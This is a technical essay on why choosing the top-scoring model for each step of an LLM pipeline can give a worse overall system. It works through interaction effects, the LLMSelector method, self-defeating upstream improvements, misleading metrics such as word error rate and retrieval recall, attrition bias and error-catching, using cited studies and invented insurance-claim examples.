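Each assumption has a different role in the proof. Without stable rankings, the best analyst depends on which reader wrote the notes, so the best one for reader A's notes may be the wrong one for reader B's. A test on perfect notes would then rank the analysts only for a pipeline with a perfect reader, which no real pipeline has.

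If improving one module can harm another, replacing the reader with a better one may make the whole system worse. For example, the analyst's prompt may still correct for an error that the new reader no longer makes.

If system performance doesn't rise with module performance, a model can get the top score for its step on a measure unrelated to the system's final result. This was the main problem in the clinical study, where the score used to choose the information-gathering model had almost no relation to diagnostic accuracy.

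### Interaction effects

Suppose the insurer tests two readers and two analysts. Reader A gets 92% of the fields right and reader B 88%. Given correct notes, analyst C decides 90% of claims correctly and analyst D 85%. Best-of-breed selection picks A and C. The following invented figures show the share of claims each pair decides correctly.

| | Analyst C (scores 90%) | Analyst D (scores 85%) | Average |
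|---|---|---|---|
| **Reader A (scores 92%)** | 70% | 80% | 75% |
| **Reader B (scores 88%)** | 82% | 76% | 79% |
| **Average** | 76% | 78% | 77% |

The two winners form the worst pair. This could happen if, as before, only B's notes include the plumber's remarks about slow leaks, analyst C believes every note, and analyst D tends to reject claims with large repair bills. D would then happen to reject many of the slow-leak claims that A's notes don't identify, but B's extra remarks would lead D to reject valid claims as well.

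The interaction effect is the difference between a pair's actual result and the result that the averages predict. The four pairs average 77%. Pairs with reader A average 2 points less than that, and pairs with analyst C average 1 point less. If these effects simply added up, A and C together would score 77 − 2 − 1 = 74%. They score 70%, so their interaction effect is −4 points. In general, for reader *r* and analyst *a*,

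interaction = *P*(*r*, *a*) − average for *r* − average for *a* + overall average.

Reader A is 12 points behind B when C is the analyst and 4 points ahead when D is, so the difference between leads is 16 points, compared with about 2 in the clinical study. In a two-by-two table, this difference is always four times the size of the interaction effect.

Best-of-breed selection can still work when components interact strongly. If a pair succeeds only when both components do their jobs, a better reader improves results more alongside a good analyst than alongside a bad one, but it is never the wrong choice. The method can fail when the reader that does better with one analyst does worse with another.

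Leads do change sign in real systems. Hua, Karne and colleagues (2026), in *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report*, measured all 81 pairings of nine models in a two-step system for questions that require facts from several documents. A planner handled the question first and could delegate the work to a solver, which had search tools. Two of the planners swapped places depending on the solver:

| Planner | Claude Opus 4.6 solves | Claude Haiku 4.5 solves |
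|---|---|---|
| **Ministral 3 8B** | 74.3% | 32.4% |
| **gpt-oss-120b** | 64.6% | 64.1% |

Ministral leads the other planner by 10 points in one column and trails it by 32 in the other. That swing of about 41 points is far too large to be luck on 199 questions. If the three assumptions held for average scores, one of the two planners would be at least as good as the other with every solver, so this reversal could not occur.

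In the same experiment, Opus 4.6 was the worst planner, even though it was the strongest of the nine models on its own. All nine systems that used it as the planner scored about 32%, because it tended to answer from memory instead of delegating. In seven of them, the solver never ran. This result isn't mainly an interaction between planner and solver, since Opus was a bad planner whatever the solver was. A good test of planning would therefore have ruled it out, while choosing the planner by general ability would not have.

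A wide spread of results across pairs is weaker evidence of interaction than it looks. In *GPTNT* (2026), pairs of models played a bomb-defusal game, and success rates across 25 pairings ranged from 6.4% to 40.9%. One of the paper's hypotheses is that some pairs coordinate better than their skill in each role would suggest. That may be right, but a strong pair would beat a weak one by a wide margin even if no pair coordinated unusually well.

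*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) examined a related setting, testing all 32 on/off combinations of five additions to an agent, such as tools, memory and planning instructions, while keeping the model the same. With a small Llama model on one benchmark, adding up each addition's separate effect explained 92% of the variance in scores. Most of that variance came from tools. Systems with tools averaged 0.204 on a scale from 0 to 1, and systems without them averaged 0.043. Liu also found additions that helped in some combinations and hurt in others. A sum of separate effects can therefore predict most of the differences between systems and still fail to identify the best one.

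### From one task to many

The three assumptions apply to each task separately, but a builder has to choose one model per step for all tasks. Best-of-breed selection can therefore fail even if all three assumptions hold.

Out of 100 claims, reader A writes a correct note for 90 and reader B for 85. Given correct notes, analyst C would decide 90 claims correctly and analyst D 85. The customer gets the right decision only if both the reader and the analyst succeed, and neither affects how well the other does its job. If A and C fail on different claims, they get 20 wrong and 80 right. If B and D fail on the same 15 difficult claims, they get 85 right. The pair with the lower individual scores gets 5 more claims right, even though every assumption holds for every claim.

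Choosing by average scores is safe if the same model is best at a step on every task. In a pipeline like this one, it is also safe if failures at different steps are independent, because end-to-end performance is then the product of the component scores. The three assumptions include neither condition.

Chen and colleagues close the gap with a theorem that also requires every training task to have exactly one optimal allocation. Because the system either passes or fails each task, exactly one combination of models passes each task. The combination that passes the most tasks is then the best overall. I don't expect many real datasets to meet this condition, because many combinations can solve an easy question.

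 Chen and colleagues' own main example breaks the condition, as the results below show, and their method works there anyway.

### How LLMSelector chooses models

The method, LLMSelector, also chooses models one step at a time, but it judges each model while it works inside the system.

1. Start with a random allocation.
2. Pick one module. For each training question, try every candidate model in that module, leave the others alone, and keep the model that performs best there.
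3. Each question now has its own preferred allocation. Adopt the most common one.
4. Go on to the next module. Stop when a full round changes nothing or the budget runs out.

Builders rarely have correct answers for the intermediate steps, so a further language model, the diagnoser, estimates how well each module did. Its prompt contains a description of the system, the question, every module's output, the final answer and the correct answer. If the final answer is right, no module gets any blame. If it is wrong, the diagnoser decides whether the module in question led to the mistake. LLMSelector then scores the module as

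*p*ⱼ(*f*, *z*) = *p̂*ⱼ(*f*, *z*) + *γp*(*f*, *z*),

where *p̂*ⱼ is the diagnoser's verdict and *γ* sets how much weight the end-to-end result receives.

Unlike an ordinary component score, this score reflects how a model handles the input it would receive in the pipeline. But it is only as reliable as the diagnoser, which can attribute a failure to the wrong module.

A later version of the paper, *LLMSELECTOR*, includes a proof that the general selection problem is computationally intractable. A fast method therefore has to rely on assumptions about the system, or it will sometimes miss the best allocation.

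### A task where best-of-breed selection works

Chen and colleagues built a synthetic test, TableArithmetic, to demonstrate the method. Each of its 100 questions contains a long table of ID numbers and small sums, and asks for the answer to the sum with a given ID. A typical sum is 48 + (10.9 > 10.11). The comparison is true and counts as 1, so the answer is 49. One module locates the sum and another solves it.

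None of ten models scored above 30% when it had to both find a sum in a table and solve it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always found the right sum but got the answer wrong because it treated 10.9 as smaller than 10.11. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved every sum correctly but usually picked the wrong one from the table. LLMSelector assigned Claude to find the sum and Gemini to solve it, and the pair scored 100%.

Chen and colleagues also ran all 25 pairings of five models on the training questions. These are the accuracies:

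| Locator | GPT-4o solves | GPT-4o mini solves | Claude solves | Gemini solves | Llama 3.1 405B solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 2% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| **Claude** | 0% | 0% | 0% | **100%** | 0% |
| **Gemini** | 2% | 0% | 0% | 24% | 0% |
| **Llama 3.1 405B** | 0% | 0% | 0% | 82% | 0% |

Choosing the best model for each step would have found the same pair, since Claude was the best locator and Gemini the best solver. The benefit of a better locator still depends heavily on the solver. Replacing Gemini with Claude as locator adds 76 points when Gemini is the solver and nothing when Claude is. But apart from a question or two, the better locator never does worse.

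The table also shows that the theorem's uniqueness condition fails here. Claude with Gemini got every question right and Llama with Gemini got 82% of them right, so most questions had at least two successful combinations.

### Why greedy search got stuck

Component scores can be misleading, but choosing models only by end-to-end performance can also fail. Greedy search changes one module at a time and keeps whichever model gives the whole system the highest accuracy. On TableArithmetic it did very badly, even with a large budget.

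Suppose the search reaches GPT-4o mini in both roles, which scores 4%, or two of the 50 training questions. Switching the locator to Claude and the solver to Gemini are both right, but neither helps alone. With only the locator switched, accuracy drops to 0% because GPT-4o mini can't solve the sums that Claude finds. With only the solver switched, accuracy stays at 4% because Gemini receives the wrong sums. Greedy search therefore never makes both changes, and two correct answers, quite possibly lucky, are enough to keep it at the original pair.

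The diagnoser lets LLMSelector avoid this problem. When Claude finds the right sum but GPT-4o mini gets it wrong, the diagnoser attributes the error only to the solver, so LLMSelector keeps Claude and then replaces the solver. It needed to try 10 allocations, while random search had to try all 25 to be sure of finding the best. An end-to-end score is the right way to test a finished system, but it can be a poor way to choose which part to change next.

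TableArithmetic is an extreme case because nearly every pairing scores close to zero. On the planner and solver task, Hua and colleagues tried hill climbing, a similar search with several random starts. It found the best pair in only 52% of runs, but the pairs it chose averaged 73.1%, close to the best possible 74.3%. Their full results suggest that a more thorough search, which tried every model in each role, would have found the best pair, because no other pair has both the best planner for its solver and the best solver for its planner.

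### Results on other tasks

Chen and colleagues tested two more kinds of system. In self-refine, one module writes an answer, another criticizes it and a third revises it. In multi-agent debate, three modules propose answers and three others debate them. The table compares LLMSelector with the best result from using one model for every module.

| Task | System | Best single model | LLMSelector |
|---|---|---|---|
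| Predicting a program's output (LiveCodeBench) | Self-refine | 89% | 95% |
| Writing a paragraph with 20 to 30 given concepts (CommonGenHard) | Self-refine | 75% | 84% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | Debate | 21% | 28% |
| Checking claims (FEVER) | Debate | 65% | 70% |
| TableArithmetic | Locate and solve | 30% | 100% |
| A reworded riddle hidden in a table (TableBias) | Locate and solve | 44% | 100% |

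The two largest gains come from synthetic tasks. On the established benchmarks, the gains are 5 to 9 points. (The paper lists an 11-point gain for CommonGenHard, which doesn't match its own accuracy figures.) The later version reports gains of 3% to 21% with reasoning models such as o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the benefit did not disappear with stronger models.

These comparisons show that mixing models can help, but not that choosing step by step finds the best mix, because only the small TableArithmetic grid has an exhaustive search to compare against. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions on module performance "are not always satisfied in practice" and point to the results as their defense. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who propose a rival method in *SCOPE*, write that such assumptions "rarely hold in practice".

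The three modules that propose answers in a debate all do the same job, so best-of-breed selection would give all three to the same model. For SimpleQA, LLMSelector instead chose GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro to propose answers, and GPT-4o for all the debating roles. This system scored 28%, compared with 20% for GPT-4o in all six roles. One question asked how many seats the Italian Communist Party lost in the 1958 election. Three copies of GPT-4o all proposed 8, which was wrong, so the debaters had no correct answer to choose. The mixed group proposed 8, 3 and −18, and the debaters correctly settled on 3.

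## Component scores that do not measure what the system needs

The proof that best-of-breed selection works uses each component's true performance inside the system, but a builder has only component scores from tests run outside the system. Those scores can be accurate for what they measure and still rank the models wrongly for the system. A test may reward something the next step doesn't need, as the coverage-to-test ratio did in the clinical study, or it may use inputs unlike those in the pipeline. A model may also behave differently when its job changes, and a narrow lead over the runner-up may be due to chance.

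### Self-defeating improvements

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, worked out a theory for systems of trained models, such as those in a self-driving car. Suppose an engineer replaces an upstream model *v* with a new version *v′*, then retrains every downstream model on the new output. The change is a self-defeating improvement if *v′* does better than *v* at its own task, but some downstream model *w* does worse at its task even after retraining. With ℓ for each model's loss on a fixed test of its own task (lower is better) and *w′* for the retrained *w*, that means

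ℓ(*v′*) ≤ ℓ(*v*) but ℓ(*w′*) > ℓ(*w*).

To see where the harm can come from, write *L*(*w*∘*v*) for the expected loss of *w* when it works on *v*'s output. Then compare *w* with three ideal models:

- *w*\* is the best possible solution to the downstream task.
- *w*† is the best possible model that has to work from *v*'s output.
- *w*‡ is the best model of the type the engineer is training, for example the best linear classifier, that works from *v*'s output.

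The gap between the actual system and the ideal one then splits into three parts:

*L*(*w*∘*v*) − *L*(*w*\*) = [*L*(*w*†∘*v*) − *L*(*w*\*)] + [*L*(*w*‡∘*v*) − *L*(*w*†∘*v*)] + [*L*(*w*∘*v*) − *L*(*w*‡∘*v*)].

The equation always holds because the intermediate terms cancel. It is useful because each bracket has a different cause. If a better *v* makes *w* worse, at least one bracket must have grown, unless the test results are noisy.

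The first bracket is the upstream error, which no downstream model could avoid because *v*'s output lacks something the task needs. It can grow when the upstream test penalizes the wrong mistakes or concentrates on the wrong cases. Wu and colleagues give the example of an image model that learns to separate cats from dogs. A version that separates them better might represent all dogs in nearly the same way, which would leave a downstream model little information for identifying breeds. The insurer's reader A has the same fault, since it gets more fields right but omits the plumber's remarks.

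The second bracket is the downstream approximation error, which arises when the information is present but the type of model downstream can't use it. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with an upstream model that places points on a plane and a downstream model that separates two classes with a straight line. The improved upstream model places the points closer to their true positions, but the true boundary between the classes is curved, so a straight line separates them less well than before.

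The third bracket is the downstream estimation error, which arises when a good enough model of the right type exists but training doesn't find it. In the paper's illustration, the downstream model has only six training examples, which are enough to learn the simple boundary in the old output but not the more complex one in the improved output.

### Errors that cancel

When two upstream models *u* and *v* work side by side and both feed *w*, an improvement to one can spoil its match with the other. Let *v*ᵤ be the ideal partner for *u*, and let *w*† now be the best downstream model given *u* and *v*. The upstream error splits again:

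upstream error = [*L*(*w*†∘(*u*, *v*)) − *L*(*w*†∘(*u*, *v*ᵤ))] + [*L*(*w*†∘(*u*, *v*ᵤ)) − *L*(*w*\*)].

Wu and colleagues call the first bracket the upstream compatibility error. It measures how much the system loses because *v* is not the ideal partner for *u*. Replacing *u* changes which partner is ideal, so an unchanged *v* can become a bad match.

Suppose the insurer has one component that extracts labor costs from a repair estimate and another that extracts materials costs, and the analyst adds the two figures. An estimate of $4,200 includes $600 to "supply and fit flooring", which the insurer's rules classify as materials. The labor component wrongly counts the $600 and the materials component wrongly omits it, so the total is correct. A new labor component that follows the rules gets a higher score, but now neither component counts the $600 and the total drops to $3,600. Retraining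 the analyst wouldn't fully solve this, because the missing amount varies from claim to claim and the analyst can't infer it from the two figures.

Correlated errors cause a related problem. In another illustration, Wu and colleagues improve *u* until it makes exactly the same predictions as *v*. Each model is at least as good as before, but *w* no longer gets the extra information that disagreements between *u* and *v* provided.

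### Better depth estimates and worse detection

Wu and colleagues then looked for the effect in a realistic system for detecting cars and pedestrians. Two cameras side by side photograph the street, and a model estimates the disparity of each point, meaning how far it shifts between the two pictures. Nearby points shift more, so

depth = *C* ÷ disparity,

where *C* is a constant of the cameras. A program converts the depths into a three-dimensional cloud of points, which the detectors use together with the pictures.

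The original disparity model was trained to minimize depth error, and the new one was trained to minimize disparity error, the measure Wu and colleagues used to score both. The new model's average disparity error was 1.21, down from 1.28 for the original. They retrained two kinds of detector, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet, on the output of each model. The scores below are average precision, which accounts for both missed objects and false alarms, on a scale from 0 to 100.

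| Detector | Original disparity model | Improved disparity model | Perfect disparities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

Perfect disparities would help every detector greatly, so the upstream step matters. But this improvement made three of the four detectors worse, and the fourth also got worse when Wu and colleagues scored it on a bird's-eye view.

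For cars, the likely cause is upstream error. Because depth is inversely proportional to disparity, a small disparity error causes a depth error that grows with the square of the distance, so it is about four times as large at 40 meters as at 20. A model that minimizes disparity errors can therefore sacrifice accuracy at distant points, where a model that minimizes depth errors has to be especially accurate. The new model's disparity error fell from 1.32 to about 1.21 within 20 meters but rose from about 1.1 to 1.2 beyond that, and most of the cars were relatively far away. Car detection dropped by only around one point, and the published scores have no margins of error, but the drop appeared with both detectors and in both views.

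The pedestrian result needs a different explanation, because Wu and colleagues scored pedestrian detection only within 20 meters, where the new disparities were better. But they had trained the detectors on pedestrians at every distance, and the distant ones now looked noisier, which apparently made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When they trained only on pedestrians within 20 meters, the new disparity model improved both detectors, raising Point-RCNN from 30.53 to 34.20 and Frustum PointNet from 44.10 to 46.14. The new disparities had contained the useful information, so the original failure was a downstream error.

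Even so, 34.20 is no better than the 34.42 that Point-RCNN had reached with the original disparities and all the training data. Removing the distant pedestrians let the detector benefit from better input, but it probably also took away useful examples.

### Downstream models that nobody retrains

In most language-model pipelines, the downstream model is a finished product. The insurer can change its reader, but it won't normally retrain the analyst to suit. The approximation and estimation errors both describe the results of training, so in this case it makes sense to merge them into one term:

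*L*(*w*∘*v*) − *L*(*w*†∘*v*).

This is how much worse the chosen analyst does with the reader's notes than the best possible analyst would. A builder then has to check both whether a new reader's notes contain what the decision requires and whether this analyst uses it.

Improving one component is more likely to harm the system when the models are fixed. Wu and colleagues count only harm that remains after retraining, which excludes cases where a downstream model had adapted to an old error and could adapt again. Without retraining, the downstream model can't adapt, so those cases remain harmful. The fix for pedestrian detection is also unavailable, because the builder doesn't control the training data.

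However, changing the analyst's prompt can partly replace retraining. Large language models are also trained on far more varied text than a small classifier with six training examples, so they probably handle unfamiliar styles of input better. The theory identifies possible causes of failure, but how often they occur in language-model pipelines has to be measured.

### Word error rate and speech translation

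Many speech translation systems have a recognizer that transcribes the speech and a translator that works from the transcript. The usual score for a recognizer is its word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words in the correct transcript.

Word error rate counts all words equally, although some matter much more than others for translation. *Why Word Error Rate Is Not a Good Metric* (He, Deng and Acero, 2011) varied how strongly a speech recognizer favored fluent word sequences while keeping the translator fixed. The setting with the lowest word error rate, 19.6%, scored 33.77 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. The best BLEU score was 1.2 points higher, at a setting with a word error rate of 24.5%.

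One example shows how a transcript with more errors could lead to a better translation. The speaker said "wanna", which one transcript recorded correctly. Another had "want to", which counted as two errors but was translated better because the translation model had learned from formal text where "want to" is common.

The experiment used a single 31-minute lecture, and the 1.2-point gain comes from choosing the best setting on the test material itself. When He and colleagues tuned the recognizer on half the sentences and tested it on the other half, the gain was 1.0 point. A current translator would handle "wanna" correctly, so the example is mainly of historical interest.

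The problem has persisted with newer models, though. Koneru, Züfle and colleagues (2025), in *KIT's Offline Speech Translation and Instruction Following Submission for IWSLT 2025*, tested two translation models, Tower and GemmaX2, without further training. The models translated English scientific talks into German from transcripts made by humans and by two speech recognizers, Whisper v3 and Phi-4. Translation quality here is measured with COMET, an automatic metric on which higher is better.

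| Transcript | Word error rate | Tower translates | GemmaX2 translates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | n/a | 83.31 | **83.62** |
| Whisper v3 | 11.49% | **81.01** | 80.74 |
| Phi-4 | **9.71%** | 79.25 | 79.12 |

Selecting the best model for each step would mean choosing Phi-4 for its low error rate and GemmaX2 for its translations of correct transcripts. Together they score 79.12, the worst of the four automatic combinations.

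The evidence against word error rate is the stronger part of this result. With both translators, Phi-4's transcripts led to translations that scored more than 1.5 points worse, and the translations were also worse on two other quality measures. Koneru and colleagues suspect that Phi-4's punctuation and capitalization were inconsistent, which word error rate doesn't measure. If so, choosing by a score that counted punctuation might have led to the right recognizer. Phi-4's lead in transcription also depended on the type of speech. On television programs, it had the highest error rate of the individual recognizers, at 20.64% compared with 16.62% for Whisper v3.

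The evidence against choosing a translator by its scores on perfect transcripts is weaker. When the transcripts come from a speech recognizer, GemmaX2 does worse relative to Tower on all three quality measures, but Tower overtakes it only on COMET, by a few tenths of a point.

Word error rate is still useful for predicting translation quality. *When End-to-End is Overkill* (2025) compared candidate transcripts of the same speech and found that the one with the best translation also had the lowest word error rate in 45.35% of cases. Choosing transcripts by word error rate would therefore miss the best translation more than half the time, but this much agreement would be unlikely if word error rate and translation quality were unrelated.

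Whether a transcript is good also depends on its purpose. Removing every "uh" and false start makes live captions easier to read, but it can change how the speaker comes across. In *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation* (2026), Züfle, Teleki and colleagues asked people to rate the emotions in 80 passages of telephone conversation. Readers perceived more intense fear and sadness in the cleaned-up transcripts than in those that kept the hesitations.

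### Retrieval relevance and correct answers

In retrieval-augmented generation, a retriever searches a collection for passages related to a question, and a language model, often called the reader, uses them to answer it. Builders commonly score retrievers by recall, the share of the relevant documents they find, or by NDCG, which also gives credit for ranking those documents near the top.

Neither score distinguishes between harmless and misleading irrelevant passages. In *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) gave six models one relevant passage and four irrelevant ones. Accuracy was 5 to 9 points lower when the irrelevant passages were misleading rather than harmless, although standard retrieval scores would be identical. They also compared ten sets of passages for each question. The rank correlation between NDCG and answer quality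 ranged from 0.24 to 0.75, depending on the model and the dataset. A new score that subtracts points for misleading passages correlated better with answer quality, at 0.40 to 0.80.

The mistakes a better retriever makes may be more harmful. Many systems include a reranker, a model that re-sorts the search results to move relevant passages to the top. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) found that the irrelevant passages in the top positions were more misleading with reranking than without it, presumably because they had to look relevant to get there. Rerankers may still help overall, since they also move more of the relevant passages to the top.

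Recall also doesn't account for information lost between the retriever and the reader, where systems often cut the retrieved text to fit a length limit. In *Recall Is Not Enough* (Bala, 2026), the retriever found all the right documents for some questions, but in 27% of these cases the answer no longer appeared in the text that the reader received. The reader gave exactly the right answer 50% of the time when it was in the text and 11% when it was not. Across all questions, recall alone explained 8.5% of the variance in answer quality, and adding whether the answer had survived the cut raised this to 25.7%.

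Bala's limit was only 160 tokens, or roughly 120 words, so a typical system would lose less. Some of the answers counted as missing were present in different words. But *Scaling Retrieval Augmented Generation with RAG Fusion* (2026) describes a similar loss in an industrial system, where searching with several versions of a question increased recall. After the results were reranked and cut, the system was no more likely to keep the right evidence than without the extra versions, and in some configurations it was less likely.

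*Can QPP Choose the Right Query Variant?* (Arabzadeh, Drozdov and colleagues, 2026) tested the selection problem more directly, using 30 rewritten versions of each of 56 questions. The versions with the best retrieval scores often did not produce the best answers.

*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) reports the most extreme figure, a correlation of −0.01 across matched configurations between NDCG and faithfulness, which is how well the retrieved text supports the claims in the answer. One configuration had an NDCG of 0.860 and a faithfulness of 0.739, while another had a slightly lower NDCG of 0.840 but a faithfulness of 0.911. The second configuration also checked its answers repeatedly, which probably explains much of its higher faithfulness. A faithful answer isn't necessarily accurate, because it may repeat a document that is wrong or irrelevant.

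In some recent comparisons, better retrieval led to better answers, as builders expect. In *From BM25 to Corrective RAG* (2026), the share of correct numerical answers rose from 0.251 with keyword search to 0.282 with a better method and 0.350 with perfect retrieval. In *Re-ranking and Late Interaction Drive Retrieval Quality* (2026), the best retriever led to the best answers and put the right scientific paper in its top three results for more than 92% of questions, about twice the rate of the best system of a more common type. When the systems found the right paper, their answers were of similar quality.

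These results are compatible with the failures. If one retriever finds the necessary document twice as often as another, that difference is likely to outweigh everything else. But a builder choosing between the best few retrievers may be comparing recall scores that differ by only a point or two, and misleading passages and later cuts can easily matter more than that.

### Scores from the wrong inputs

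A component score can measure the right skill and still mislead if the test cases differ from the ones the component will receive. In retrieval, the best configuration can depend on the size of the collection. Levy and colleagues found that one configuration had the best NDCG with 5,000 and 15,000 documents, but another scored higher at 25,000 and was 13.7% better at 200,000. A builder who tested on a small sample of a company's files would have picked the wrong configuration for the full collection.

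A subtler version arises when a builder runs the whole pipeline and scores each step only on the cases that reach it. Sharma, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agents for Photonic Integrated Circuit Design Automation*, did this with a system that turns written requests into layouts for chips that guide light. Seven models each made five attempts at 102 requests, and an attempt ended at the first fatal error. The error rate for a step was therefore

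failures at the step ÷ attempts that reached the step.

Each model made 45 attempts at the nine hardest requests. Gemini-2.5-pro completed four, and Gemini-1.5-pro completed none. Gemini-1.5-pro failed 44 attempts at the first step, which identifies the parts the chip needs. Its one remaining attempt passed the second and third steps, giving it an error rate of 0% at both, and then failed at the fourth. Gemini-2.5-pro got 18 attempts to the second step and failed half of them there. A builder who compared only these error rates would give the second step to Gemini-1.5-pro, even though it completed fewer attempts.

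Sharma and colleagues call this attrition bias and warn against relying on the figures. One attempt is too few to judge by, but more data doesn't remove the bias, because the cases that reach the analyst tend to be easier. Suppose the insurer has 60 easy claims and 40 hard ones, and an analyst decides 95% of the easy claims and 50% of the hard ones correctly. If the reader passes all 100 to the analyst, the analyst gets 77 right, for a score of 77%. If a weaker reader fails to pass on 30 of the hard claims, the same analyst gets 62 of the remaining 70 right, for a score of 89%.

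When each model does every step itself, attrition bias favors models that are bad at the early steps, since they face easier cases later. Giving all the candidates the same inputs would address this. Sharma and colleagues did this for the layout step, which is ordinary software, but not for the three steps before it, because their inputs depend on how the first step interpreted the request. Giving every model correct inputs isn't a full solution, since no real pipeline supplies perfect ones.

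### A different job in the pipeline

Some models behave differently once they become components. In the cases above, o3-mini improved when it got a separate gathering step, while Claude Opus 4.6 did badly as a planner.

A setting that helps a model reason can also make its output unusable. When Sharma and colleagues switched on the "detailed thinking" mode in Nvidia's Nemotron, the model often inserted comments in the wrong places, which crashed the program that read its output, so they had to turn the mode off. With Claude Opus 4, however, the equivalent setting reduced errors in drawing the circuits from 20% to 9% on requests with 3 to 15 parts. They couldn't have learned from a general reasoning score which model could think at length and still produce a usable file.

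### Leads that could be luck

Even a well-designed test can pick the wrong model if the candidates are close. On the 93 easier chip requests, OpenAI's o1 succeeded 47% of the time on a single attempt, Claude Opus 4 45% and Gemini-2.5-pro 44%. With five attempts per request, the order reversed, with Gemini-2.5-pro at 58%, Claude at 57% and o1 at 56%. That two-point gap between first and last is about two requests. Perhaps o1 is more consistent and Gemini benefits more from retries, but differences this small could also be chance.

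If two models take the same test of *N* cases, only the cases where they disagree say anything about which is better. Let *b* be the number that only the first model gets right and *c* the number that only the second gets right. The lead is (*b* − *c*) ÷ *N*, and its standard error is approximately

√(*b* + *c*) ÷ *N*.

Suppose the insurer tests two readers on 500 old claims. Reader A correctly handles 40 claims that reader B gets wrong, and B correctly handles 30 that A gets wrong. A leads by 2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.7. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −1.3 to 5.3 points, so B could still be the better reader.

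Two models with almost the same score can differ greatly in ways the test ignores, such as how often they copy a plumber's remark. Choosing the wrong one can therefore do real harm even when the gap in their scores is small. Best-of-breed selection picks the higher scorer and gives no weight to the unmeasured differences. In the clinical study, Gemini Flash became the diagnostician because it scored slightly higher, and its tendency to invent missing test results played no part in the choice.

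## Errors that multiply, and errors that later steps catch or miss

A common explanation for disappointing pipelines is that errors compound. If a system succeeds only when all *n* of its steps do, and each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, the system succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. At 95% per step, a three-step system succeeds about 86% of the time and a ten-step system about 60%.

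The arithmetic is correct, but it can't explain why a system built from the best model for each step would perform worse than one with weaker components. That can happen only if later steps respond differently to different models' mistakes.

### Why multiplication favors the best components

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, spell out what the formula assumes: accuracy stays the same from step to step, steps fail independently, and the model never corrects an error. Under these assumptions, the number of steps a model can complete with success rate *s* is about

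ln *s* ÷ ln *p*.

At 95% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of completing 13 or 14 steps. At 99%, it has the same chance of completing about 69, so four more percentage points of accuracy let it handle a task about five times as long.

If the steps have different accuracies, the system's success rate is their product, *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ. Replacing an analyst that is right 90% of the time with one that is right 95% of the time multiplies the insurer's success rate by 95/90, whichever reader and writer it uses. The best model for each step therefore gives the largest product, so compounding is a reason to use the best components, and a rank reversal is impossible.

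A later step sometimes detects and repairs a mistake, so the assumption that nothing corrects an error is weak. Some mistakes are easier to detect than others.

### How the less accurate model can win

Suppose the insurer's analyst can pass a claim with a suspicious note to an employee, who checks the documents and decides the claim correctly. Let *a* be the share of notes the reader gets right, *c* the share of correct notes that lead to a correct decision, and *r* the share of wrong notes that still lead to a correct decision because the analyst catches the error. Then

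*P* = *ac* + (1 − *a*)*r*.

Reader A gets 95% of notes right, but its mistakes look plausible. It might write $2,400 instead of $4,200, and the analyst catches only 10% of such errors. Reader B gets 90% right, but its mistakes are often obvious, such as a missing total or a repair dated before the leak, and the analyst catches 70% of them. With either reader, the analyst decides 95% of claims correctly when the note is correct. Out of 10,000 claims:

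| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct notes | 9,500 | 9,000 |
| Correct decisions from correct notes | 9,025 | 8,550 |
| Wrong notes | 500 | 1,000 |
| Correct decisions after a caught error | 50 | 700 |
| **All correct decisions** | **9,075 (90.75%)** | **9,250 (92.5%)** |

B makes twice as many mistakes and still gives the better system. Rearranging the formula makes the reason clearer:

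*P* = *c* − (1 − *a*)(*c* − *r*).

Each wrong note lowers the chance of a correct decision by *c* − *r*, which is 0.85 for A's mistakes and 0.25 for B's. Each of A's mistakes therefore lowers that chance 3.4 times as much, so B is the better choice as long as it makes fewer than 3.4 times as many mistakes as A.

The reversal happens only if the analyst catches a much larger share of B's mistakes than of A's. If the analyst caught the same share of both, the pipeline with A would be more accurate at any catch rate below 95%. When the analyst catches 10% of A's mistakes, it has to catch more than 52.5% of B's for the pipeline with B to be more accurate. An ordinary component score doesn't measure this difference because it counts every wrong note the same.

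Catching an error helps only if the system can then fix it. The pipeline in the clinical study could not order missing tests once the diagnosis step had begun.

### Stronger models make errors that are harder to catch

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how catch rates differ between real models. Fifteen models solved problems in math, general knowledge and logical reasoning, then judged one another's solutions without seeing the correct answers. For a fair comparison, the paper measured catch rates only on problems that every model sometimes got wrong.

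One checker, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong math solutions from the small model Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the checkers showed the same pattern. Weaker models often contradicted themselves, while a stronger model might overlook one case early on and then reason consistently from its mistake.

If a pipeline repaired every error that this checker rejected, and the next step were 95% accurate on correct input, the weaker model would be the better choice until it made about 2.9 times as many errors as the stronger one. An 8-billion-parameter model may well make more than that.

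In the pair of models that Zhou and colleagues highlight, checking the solutions narrowed the stronger model's lead but did not reverse it. Gemma2-27B beat Gemma2-9B by 10.3 points on 181 fairly easy math problems, and by 2.5 points after GPT-4o discarded the solutions it judged wrong. Across the full sets of problems, checking typically closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weaker model and a stronger one. So the mechanism in the insurer's example is real, but a reversal probably requires two models of fairly similar accuracy. Two such models may also make errors that are about equally easy to catch, unless they differ in some other way.

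### What a wrong input does to the next model

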